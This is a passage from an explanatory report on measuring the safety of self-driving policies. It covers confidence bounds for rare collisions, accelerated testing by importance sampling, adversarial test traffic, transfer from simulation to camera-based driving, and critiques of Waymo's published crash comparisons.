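A collision rate is hard to interpret without knowing which traffic model was used, including its version and any repairs. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues fixed a fault in Waymax's IDM cars before testing Gigaflow, but took the other systems' results from an earlier paper by Fu and colleagues. The repair could account for some of Gigaflow's tenfold lead, but probably not much of it.

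Reports of benchmark scores should also state what information the policy received. CARLA's official leaderboard bans the use of the simulator's own information, so entrants must rely on cameras and other sensors. Gigaflow received the exact position of every road user, as did the system it beat. The comparison between those two is fair, but neither score is comparable with those on the official leaderboard. nuPlan's developers tested one learned planner with realistic errors in the size and position of other road users, and its score fell only from 0.67 to 0.64, but the test did not simulate missed detections. On a 100-point measure that combines missed and false detections, a typical onboard detector scored 59.5 for pedestrians, compared with 75.1 for the system that labelled nuPlan's data. Planners in nuPlan therefore receive more reliable information about pedestrians than they would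 on a real car.

Excluding scenes can affect a benchmark's results as much as noise does. nuPlan leaves out night and heavy rain because they would have made its labels less accurate, but pedestrians are also hard to see in those conditions. Researchers who discard faulty scenes should discard the same ones for every system and give results with and without them. Without the 78 Waymax scenes that started in collision, Gigaflow's collision rate falls from 0.43% to about 0.25%, while the best earlier system's falls only from 4.59% to about 4.4%. Most of those 78 collisions involved a pedestrian, so researchers should also state how many encounters with pedestrians remain.

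Researchers should set the rule for assigning fault before they see the results, and have someone judge the collisions without knowing which system was driving. They should also report total collisions alongside at-fault collisions, because a collision can injure a pedestrian regardless of who is at fault.

Benchmarks should report results separately for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, because an overall average can hide poor results for one group. In nuPlan's own results, its IDM planner scored 0.76 overall in reactive traffic but 0.38 in scenes where the car should wait for a pedestrian to cross. A learned planner scored 0.67 overall and 0.24 in those scenes. These scores also reflect progress and comfort, so they do not show how many pedestrians either planner hit.

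## How much testing rare collisions require

Yan and Liu's multi-agent policy had no collisions in 500 simulated merges or in 100 merges into recorded traffic. Its collision rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate compatible with each result.

Suppose a car collides with probability p in each merge, and one merge has no bearing on the next. The chance of n merges in a row without a collision is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

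(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if a test of n merges has no collisions, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 3/n. After 500 merges without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6%, and after 100 it could be as high as 3%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show that. At a rate of 0.6%, a commuter who merges twice a day would average more than four collisions a year. The filtered cars at the Aachen roundabout covered 115 km without a collision, which rules out only rates above about one collision per 38 km.

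### The distance needed on real roads

The same rule works for distance. If human drivers average one death per D kilometres, a fleet has to drive 3D kilometres without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, is the usual source of this argument for automated cars. It used the American death rate of 2013 to calculate a required distance of 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that similar arguments appeared in aerospace more than twenty years earlier.

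The table repeats the calculation with current American figures. The crash and injury figures are for 2024, from NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). The death figures are estimates for 2025, from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). The last column assumes Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 40 km/h.

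| Event | Human drivers: one per | Distance needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 0.86 million km | 2.6 million km | 27 days |
| Person injured | 2.2 million km | 6.6 million km | 10 weeks |
| Pedestrian injured | 74 million km | 220 million km | 6 years |
| Cyclist injured | 100 million km | 300 million km | 9 years |
| Any death | 146 million km | 440 million km | 12 years |
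| Pedestrian killed | 820 million km | 2.5 billion km | 70 years |
| Cyclist killed | 4.7 billion km | 14 billion km | 400 years |

Observed robotaxi crash rates can therefore answer questions about common crashes long before they can answer questions about deaths.

A test that counts all deaths together also provides little evidence about the risk to pedestrians and cyclists. A fleet that drove 440 million km without killing anyone would have matched human drivers' overall death rate. But the result would still be compatible with a pedestrian death rate more than five times that of human drivers, and a cyclist death rate about 30 times theirs.

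The benchmarks in the second column are rough. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles but count only once, so the first row understates how often the average car is in a crash. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true number of crashes is about twice the reported number, which would halve the distance in the first row. The national figures also include motorways, where there are hardly any pedestrians, so a fleet that works only in city centres needs a benchmark from city centres.

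Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably not complete the test without a death. Over 440 million km, it would have 1.5 deaths on average and only a 22% chance of none. A single death would raise the required distance by 58%. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, rather than merely no worse, takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if automated cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would need to drive about 18 billion km to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

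### Trials that are neither independent nor identical

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that each has the same chance of a collision. Driving tests often break both assumptions.

Yan and Liu trained five versions of their policy from different random seeds and averaged the results. With no collisions in 500 merges for each version, pooling all 2,500 merges gives an upper bound of 0.12% on the average collision rate of the five policies, but a manufacturer would deploy only one. For judging the training method, the sample is only five runs, so even if all five produced good policies, the method could still produce a bad one up to 45% of the time. Reusing the same starting positions for every seed would weaken the evidence further, because the 2,500 merges would then contain only 500 different situations.

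Testing on one map causes a similar problem. Suppose a policy always crashes at one ramp in ten because of the ramp's layout, such as a short merging lane, and never crashes at the others. If the developers pick one ramp at random and test the policy there 500 times, they have a 90% chance of seeing no crashes. Testing it once at each of 500 ramps would almost certainly expose the fault.

A software update changes the collision probability, so strictly speaking, the kilometres driven before it are evidence only about the old software. Kalra and Paddock's fleet covers about 3 million km a month, so with monthly updates it could complete only the first row of the table. A company can reasonably carry over some of the old evidence when little has changed, but it then needs grounds for believing that the update did no harm. Isele and colleagues' shielded car went 20,000 turns without a collision,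 but it was learning throughout, so the bound of 0.015% applies to a mixture of policies and not to the final one.

### Making dangerous behaviour more common

A simulator such as Gigaflow can cover enormous distances, but only when testing the driving policy alone. A complete driving system that processes camera images runs much more slowly, and a real car on a test track can only run in real time. Accelerated testing reduces the number of runs needed by making other road users behave dangerously more often, then correcting the results for that higher frequency, a statistical method called importance sampling.

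1. Developers build a model of natural traffic, which gives the probability P(x) of any behaviour x by the other road users.
2. They choose test traffic in which dangerous behaviour has a higher probability, q(x).
3. They run the car in the test traffic and give each crash a weight of P(x) / q(x).
4. They add up the weights of all the crashes and divide by the number of runs.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one merge in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 2% of those cut-ins and never otherwise. If the test traffic includes a dangerous cut-in in half of all merges, each crash gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 when estimating the real crash rate.

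| | Natural traffic | Test traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 50 million | 10,000 |
| Dangerous cut-ins | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 2 per million | 2 per million |

The test reaches the same answer with a five-thousandth of the merges. Without the weights, it would give a crash rate of 1%.

The method works this well only if the designers exaggerate the dangers that cause the crashes. Suppose the car also crashes in one ordinary merge per million, for a reason nobody suspected, which raises its true rate from 2 to 3 per million. The test includes only 5,000 ordinary merges, and in 99.5% of such tests none of them ends in a crash, so the estimate stays at about 2. In the remaining 0.5%, a single ordinary crash has a weight of about 2 and brings the estimate to around 200 per million. The estimates are unbiased, meaning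 correct on average, but almost every individual test gives the wrong number. If the test traffic leaves out a dangerous behaviour entirely, the estimate is too low even on average.

### Traffic trained to challenge the tested car

In a real test, x is a long sequence of actions by many vehicles, and its weight is the product of the ratios for every action. The weight is about 0.00007 if the test traffic makes each of 100 actions 10% more likely than in natural traffic, and nearly 38,000 if it makes each 10% less likely. With weights this uneven, a few crashes dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*. Their simulated vehicles behave naturally nearly all the time, with ratios of exactly 1, and act dangerously only at selected moments.

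Choosing those moments is a reinforcement learning problem. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a network to decide when a nearby vehicle should attempt a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability. The network loses reward for crashes with large weights, which make the estimate noisy, rather than gaining reward for every crash.

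The rarity of crashes makes large collision penalties hard to learn from, and it is a problem for testing too. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes it as a general obstacle to using deep learning where safety matters. The "dense" method discards every moment at which a crash is not a realistic possibility within about a second, and joins the remaining moments together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

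The table shows how many runs it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
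| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two tests, a real Lincoln running Autoware's driving software drove around an empty track and responded to simulated vehicles, which the simulator presented to the software as if they were on the road.

On the two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of runs in the trained traffic, about 20,000 times the natural rate of 0.158 crashes per million runs. After reweighting, the rate from the trained traffic agreed with the natural rate. Feng and colleagues checked this with 234 million runs in natural traffic, but that many runs contain only about 37 crashes at the natural rate, so the check could easily miss a 25% error. Nobody can check the two largest speed-ups this way, because it would require driving a real car through more than 20 million runs.

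Later work has extended the method. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) adapts the test traffic to the car being tested, because traffic that exposes one car's weaknesses may miss another's. *TeraSim* (2025) is an open-source simulator for finding unsafe events that the developers had not anticipated.

### The model of natural traffic

Feng and colleagues assume that the crash rate in their simulated natural traffic represents real-world safety, because they built that traffic from driving data. Reweighting cannot test this assumption, and running the test for longer makes the estimate more precise without correcting errors in the simulated traffic. If real drivers in the merge example cut in dangerously once in 2,000 merges instead of once in 10,000, the true crash rate is 10 per million, not 2.

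The rule of three also applies to the recordings. A manoeuvre that never appears in 30,000 recorded merges could still occur in one merge in 10,000. If the model gives it a probability of zero because it was never recorded, any crash it causes in the test has a weight of zero and is left out of the estimate. Accelerated testing shifts much of the work from driving the automated car to observing people. This is an improvement because human traffic is plentiful and recording it endangers nobody, but rare behaviour remains just as hard to record.

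The October 2026 version of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* says that a traffic model built from ordinary driving may produce crashes at the wrong rate. It corrects the model by giving simulated drivers human errors, each with its own probability, and adjusting those probabilities until each type of crash is about as common as in real crash statistics. The adjustment assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. This is only roughly true for small changes, so the program repeats the adjustment in steps. Part II of the paper compares the simulated crash rate with Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021.

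Matching crash statistics is a clear improvement, but it does not determine how often each error occurs. For example, distraction and tailgating can both cause rear-end crashes, and different mixtures of the two can produce the same total. An automated car may cope well with one and badly with the other, so its estimated crash rate depends on which mixture the program happens to use. Crash records also leave out mistakes that did not lead to a crash because someone else braked in time, which an automated car might not do.

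### Why an adversarial failure is not a crash rate

Feng and colleagues also trained traffic simply to cause as many crashes as possible. In one crash, three vehicles boxed in the tested car: one cut in from the right, one moved across from behind on the left, and one accelerated from behind on the right. If each manoeuvre had a natural probability of one in a thousand, and the drivers acted independently, all three would coincide once in a billion such moments. Perhaps no driver could have escaped. Such a crash can still help engineers find a fault, but they can't use it to estimate how often the car will crash unless they know its natural probability.

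*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the volume of dangerous scenarios, meaning how much of the space of possible situations is unsafe for a car. This avoids having to estimate how likely each situation is, but it cannot replace a crash rate. As the paper shows, a crash rate is the same measure with each scenario weighted by its probability, and the weights can reverse which of two cars ranks as safer. A car that fails in ten scenarios that each occur once in a billion trips has a lower crash rate than one that fails in a single scenario that occurs once in a million.

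*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to make adversarial tests more realistic by finding real crashes that resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated traffic. This should produce fewer crashes that no human driver would cause. Real crashes show how people crash, but estimating a crash rate also requires data on how often people drove through similar scenes safely.

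Passing an adversarial test can be just as misleading. When Feng and colleagues trained the hostile traffic with ordinary reinforcement learning, it did not raise the tested car's crash rate, but traffic trained with dense reinforcement learning did raise it for the same car.

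## Evidence from real sensors and public roads

Most self-play policies described so far received an exact list of nearby road users. A car on a public road must use sensor data, move on real tyres and deal with people who never trained with it. Since June 2026, several groups have connected self-play policies to camera images. Physical trials are rarer. The crash records of robotaxi fleets come closest to everyday driving, but they reflect much more than the driving policy.

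### Connecting a self-play policy to cameras

Rendering realistic images is too slow for large-scale self-play. *TerraTransfer++* reports 30 rendered frames a second, compared with 175,000 steps a second in a simulator that uses lists of objects instead of images. Applied Intuition therefore trains the policy to drive in the faster simulator first, then trains it to work from images.

1. A teacher policy learns by self-play in TerraZero. One part of its network condenses the lists of roads and road users into a short set of numbers, and another part, the head, turns those numbers into probabilities for 12 actions.
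2. The developers freeze the head. They replace the parts that read the lists with a general-purpose image network, also frozen, and train only small adapters that connect it to the head.
3. For each of 1.83 million real frames from nuPlan, the teacher receives the list of objects and the student receives the camera images. Training adjusts the adapters until teacher and student give each action a similar probability. A second loss makes the student treat two scenes as similar when the teacher does.

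The student therefore learns what the self-play policy would do in each scene and never copies a human action. It does get one piece of information from the human driver, because its goal is the point where the recorded drive ended. This stage took 10 hours on eight GPUs, after 96 hours of self-play on 16 GPUs.

Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, add an intermediate step using Gigapixel, a simulator that draws the world as plain boxes from the driver's viewpoint. The student drives every car in this box world, while a teacher with exact information computes the action it would take in the same situations. The researchers then retrain only the part of the student that processes images, using real images paired with box drawings of the same scenes.

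The adapted student performed better when the rest of the network stayed fixed. In one test on realistic images, it scored 33.2 out of 100. The score fell to 18.5 when the researchers no longer required the two images in a pair to produce similar internal features, and to 15.8 when they also let the planning part change.

### Scores on reconstructed streets

Both groups tested their policies on HUGSim, which rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions and renders what the car's cameras would show as it moves. Its score combines progress along the route with safety and comfort. The second benchmark, NAVSIM, scores a plan for the next four seconds, so it doesn't test how a policy handles situations created by its own earlier driving.

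On 436 HUGSim scenes, the *TerraTransfer++* student, which uses cameras, scored 54.8 out of 100. Its teacher, which received exact information instead, scored only 1.4 points higher, at 56.2. The best earlier camera-based system scored 42.8. On an older set of 345 scenes, the student scored 51.8, *DriveZero* 46.6 and the best Gigapixel policy 38.5. This second comparison favours *TerraTransfer++*, because it was scored with a stand-in plan that always met the comfort limits, whereas the other two had to submit their own plans.

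The student's training also included 300,000 images rendered from the HUGSim test scenes, covering 10% of their total route length. The June version of *TerraTransfer++* did not use such images, and it led the best earlier system by only 49.0 to 45.2 on the 88 scenes it was tested on. In October the lead on those scenes was 63.6 to 45.2. The teacher had improved by a similar amount, so the extra images may explain little of the gain, but the June result is the cleaner test of driving on unfamiliar streets.

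A planner can also have a high overall score but a thin safety margin. On NAVSIM's first version, the *TerraTransfer++* planner scored 95.5 overall and the largest *DriveZero* model 95.3, but on the time-to-collision part of the score, *TerraTransfer++* had 92.2 and *DriveZero* 97.3.

HUGSim's hardest scenes reward the wrong behaviour because other vehicles sometimes drive into the ego vehicle whatever it does. A policy that accelerates straight ahead without reacting scores 22.7 in these scenes, compared with 16.2 for the *TerraTransfer++* student. A policy trained by imitation also beat Rowe and colleagues' self-play policy there, apparently because it drove fast enough to escape. Its collisions would be much more dangerous to a pedestrian, however, because their average speed across the whole benchmark was 5.3 m/s, compared with 1.9 m/s for the self-play policy.

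Rowe and colleagues also tested whether training with multiple agents helped. A student that controlled only one car during training scored 30.1 on HUGSim, compared with 33.2 for the self-play student, though it did slightly better on the second-hardest group of scenes. *DriveZero* found no consistent advantage from self-play. The benefit of self-play for camera-based driving therefore seems modest so far.

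These results provide even less evidence about pedestrians. In Gigapixel, pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements. The June version of *TerraTransfer++* lists limited exposure to pedestrians and cyclists among its weaknesses, along with incomplete support for traffic lights and no way to learn from brake lights or hand signals. In the October version, self-play still trains only the vehicles.

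### Hidden road users

A teacher policy with exact information about the scene can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van. A student policy that copies it learns to brake for a reason that is missing from its camera images. If the teacher speeds past a blind corner because its data show an empty side street, the student learns to speed past blind corners.

*Pictura*, from the car-parts maker Valeo, tests whether a driving policy reacts to road users it cannot see. Its policy, Alberti, learned by self-play directly from computer-drawn camera views over about 35 million km. The researchers removed nearby road users from frozen scenes 88,000 times and recorded how the probability of braking changed. Removing a fully hidden road user made no difference to Alberti, but it changed the behaviour of a policy trained with exact information.

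In hundreds of paired tests, both policies took over a car approaching a blind corner. Alberti slowed down whether or not a car was hidden there. The policy with exact information accelerated when the corner was empty, which a real car could not detect.

In its own training world at medium traffic density, Alberti had more collisions than a comparable policy without cameras (a rate of 0.060 against 0.037) and ran far more red lights (0.058 against 0.009), perhaps because a distant light covers only a few pixels. On road layouts from Waymo's recordings, it had the lower collision rate (0.006 against 0.029). But Valeo's researchers rendered those scenes too, and nobody has yet connected Alberti to real camera images. Until someone does, the policies that work with real images are the ones that risk copying decisions based on information missing from their input.

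### Robots, racing drones and full-size cars

Crashes between small laboratory vehicles do little damage. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026) provides a benchmark for multi-agent policies in such a laboratory, and *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses the move from simulation to hardware. Vehicles that communicate with each other belong to the connected-fleet setting, so success there would be weak evidence that a car can drive safely among pedestrians.

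The most detailed physical results come from drones. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a racing policy in simulation against its own earlier versions and policies trained in other ways. They then flew it on 220-gram drones at up to 22 m/s around a 75 m track with seven gates. A motion-capture system tracked the drones, so the trial tested real flight but not perception. The human opponent was Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion.

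| Race | Number of races | Course completed by the policy | Course completed by the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two policy drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three policy drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four policy drones | 3 | 91% | – |
| One policy drone and the human | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three policy drones and the human | 4 | 92% | 58% |

Schaepper often hit gates or lost control while trying to catch up. A policy drone and the human's drone touched once in nine races. With so few races, the true contact rate could be as high as 43%. One pilot also cannot represent the range of human behaviour.

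The simulated races that accompanied these flights are more informative about training. Four drones that had learned together almost never collided, because each had settled on its own racing line. When four copies of one of those policies raced, they completed only about 60% of the course. Policies trained against the varied mix of opponents completed about 90%. This supports training with varied partners, in a physical system where crashes are expensive. Unlike road traffic, though, a race has no right-of-way rules, no pedestrians and no participants who would prefer to wait.

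*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives two reasons why a policy can drive well in a simulator and fail on a full-size car. The policy may expect an exact overhead map that no real car has, and its commands are tuned to the physics of the simulated car. The researchers convert both the map input and the commands, and run a policy trained in the CARLA simulator on a full-size car without further training. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, guided the policy's reinforcement learning, so the trial is evidence about transfer more than about self-play. *Sim2Real-AD* describes similar deployments of such models on full-size vehicles as "very limited".

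Isele and colleagues' check on a real car involved only one learning vehicle, and the Tartu group's deployment is still a long-term goal.

### What companies have disclosed

Several companies have said that they use self-play or reinforcement learning, but the trained policy does not always drive the vehicle.

| Company | What the training produces | Where the trained policy drives |
|---|---|---|
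| Mobileye | A system that proposes driving actions | On the road, with a separate system approving each action |
| PlusAI | Simulated traffic that generates training examples | In simulation |
| Applied Intuition | A camera-based driving policy | In benchmarks |
| Valeo | A policy trained on drawn camera views | In simulation |
| Apple | Gigaflow's driving policy | In simulation |

Mobileye has the longest public record. Mobileye (2018) described two systems already operating in a fleet of automated cars. One, trained offline by reinforcement learning, proposed actions, and the other approved or rejected them. Schwiger reports that in 2026 Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, said the company had "fully productized" multi-agent reinforcement learning in its decision-making system. His statement is good evidence that Mobileye uses the method, but it does not show how many collisions the method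 prevents.

PlusAI uses self-play less directly, to drive the simulated traffic that SuperDrive learns from. The company also says that SuperDrive updates its own policy after simulated interactions, so it is unclear whether self-play trains only the traffic or SuperDrive as well. PlusAI does not disclose whether a policy trained by self-play ever controls a truck.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report only simulated driving for Gigaflow. Some of the researchers behind Gigapixel work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, but that does not show that Torc's trucks use the method.

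### Waymo's crash record

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes the crash record of its cars on its *Safety Impact* page. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires every operator to file. Waymo compares them with police records of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways for both.

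| Crashes in which | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone was injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Anyone was seriously injured or killed | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| The car hit a pedestrian, with injury | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| The car hit a cyclist, with injury | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| The car hit a motorcyclist, with injury | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

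The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation, which assumes that crashes are independent and that the human figure is exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the human benchmark. Chance alone cannot explain any of the five reductions.

Injury crashes per million miles varied by city, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the rate for human drivers ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction relative to human drivers was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

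The reductions also vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The 88 rear-end crashes make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. The published totals include crashes where the Waymo hit another vehicle and crashes where it was hit, so they do not show whether sudden braking contributed.

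In September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That number is the difference between the injury crashes expected from a human benchmark and those that actually occurred, assuming one injured person per crash, so it depends on the benchmark as much as on Waymo's record.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

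### Is the human benchmark fair?

Whether Waymo's pedestrian crash rate is better or worse than that of human drivers depends on the benchmark. Its seven pedestrian crashes amount to one per 62 million km, slightly worse than the national rate of one injured pedestrian per 74 million km. But it is much better than the human benchmark for the streets Waymo drives on, which is one per 4.7 million km, about 16 times the national rate.

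Crash rates on city streets should differ greatly from those in the country as a whole. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. The claimed advantage for pedestrians therefore depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the local benchmark.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury figures to compensate. It acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities. Without this correction, the expected number of pedestrian crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and the reduction falls from 93% to 89%. For cyclists, the reduction falls from 86% to 80%. Both reductions therefore remain large without the correction. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

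Another objection is that the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of its cars on roads as they are, and that a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how far they drive. The benchmark is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a careful driver.

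Newer cars may also be safer than the average car. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This is only a partial check, but car age seems to explain little of the difference.

One objection to Waymo's injury figures is that robotaxis sometimes drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy in an empty Waymo too. The objection is weak for pedestrians and cyclists, since an empty car can injure them just as badly. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also objects to Waymo's mileage milestones, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*.

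Waymo's comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers only partly accounts for road conditions. It adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the available mileage data are annual averages, even though crashes are more frequent late at night. None of the five areas it covers gets much snow.

Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with human crashes per mile, instead of crashed vehicles per mile, would make robotaxis look worse than they are. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so the mistake would make the fleet's risk relative to human drivers look about 1.7 times as high as it is.

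Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records do not count untouched vehicles either. This keeps the comparison consistent, but a cyclist who swerves around a stopped robotaxi and falls would not appear in the results.

### Close calls and blocked cycle lanes

A crash rate also leaves out encounters that ended without contact. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that drew on police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and videos. CNN documented hundreds of incidents, including some in which cars allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians or entered construction zones. San Francisco residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. One cyclist is suing Waymo over brain and spinal injuries, alleging that she collided with Waymo vehicles that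 were blocking a bike lane.

Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That may well be true, but complaints and videos don't establish a rate, and there is no comparable count for human drivers. Arizona lawmakers proposed that companies report near misses to regulators, but the bill did not advance. Such reports would help most with pedestrians and cyclists, whose injury crashes are too few to quickly show a change in the cars' behaviour.

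Other problems led Waymo and California to act. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several drove into floodwater, and restricted its service in severe weather. In May 2026 it suspended freeway trips in the Bay Area and three other places while it reviewed how its cars handle construction zones. California adopted rules that let police issue citations to the operators of automated vehicles.

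### Test drivers hurt by hard braking

Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025 from unexpected braking and swerving. The news site TechCrunch obtained the figures, which come from the US workplace-safety agency. Zoox test drivers said their cars were still braking too hard in July 2026, often because the system had detected something that was not there.

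In one case, a Waymo braked so hard after it detected children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. The braking may have been the right decision, since a collision can hurt a pedestrian far more than hard braking hurts a passenger, but braking that hard for a false detection would risk injury without protecting anyone.

The 24 injuries do not give a rate without the hours or miles that the test drivers covered, and test cars may run software that the public never rides in. But the injuries do show a gap in Waymo's crash comparison, which covers driverless trips and requires contact with the car. It would leave out a passenger whose neck is injured when the car brakes unnecessarily.

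### One crash rate, many causes

Waymo's figures describe the "Waymo Driver" as a whole. Its sensors scan for people both day and night. The system follows the speed limit and can't be impaired by alcohol. In unusual situations, a car can request more information from a remote worker, which Waymo says is part of the reason it could expand safely. The company also decides where its cars go and stops them in bad weather. The figures combine years of different software and hardware, although recent versions account for most of the distance.

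As an invented example, suppose that better sensors, obeying the speed limit and choosing where and when to drive each halved the crash rate. Together they would reduce it by 87.5%, more than the 82% reduction in Waymo's injury crashes, even if the training method contributed nothing. A low crash rate therefore cannot be credited to self-play or any other single method, and a high one would not prove that the training had failed.

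To isolate the effect of the training method, an operator could run two policies on identical cars, on the same streets and with the same remote support. If the new policy halved Waymo's current rate of injury crashes, each policy would need to drive about 110 million km for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For crashes that injure cyclists, each would need to drive about 2.2 billion km, and their combined distance would be ten times what Waymo's cars have driven so far.
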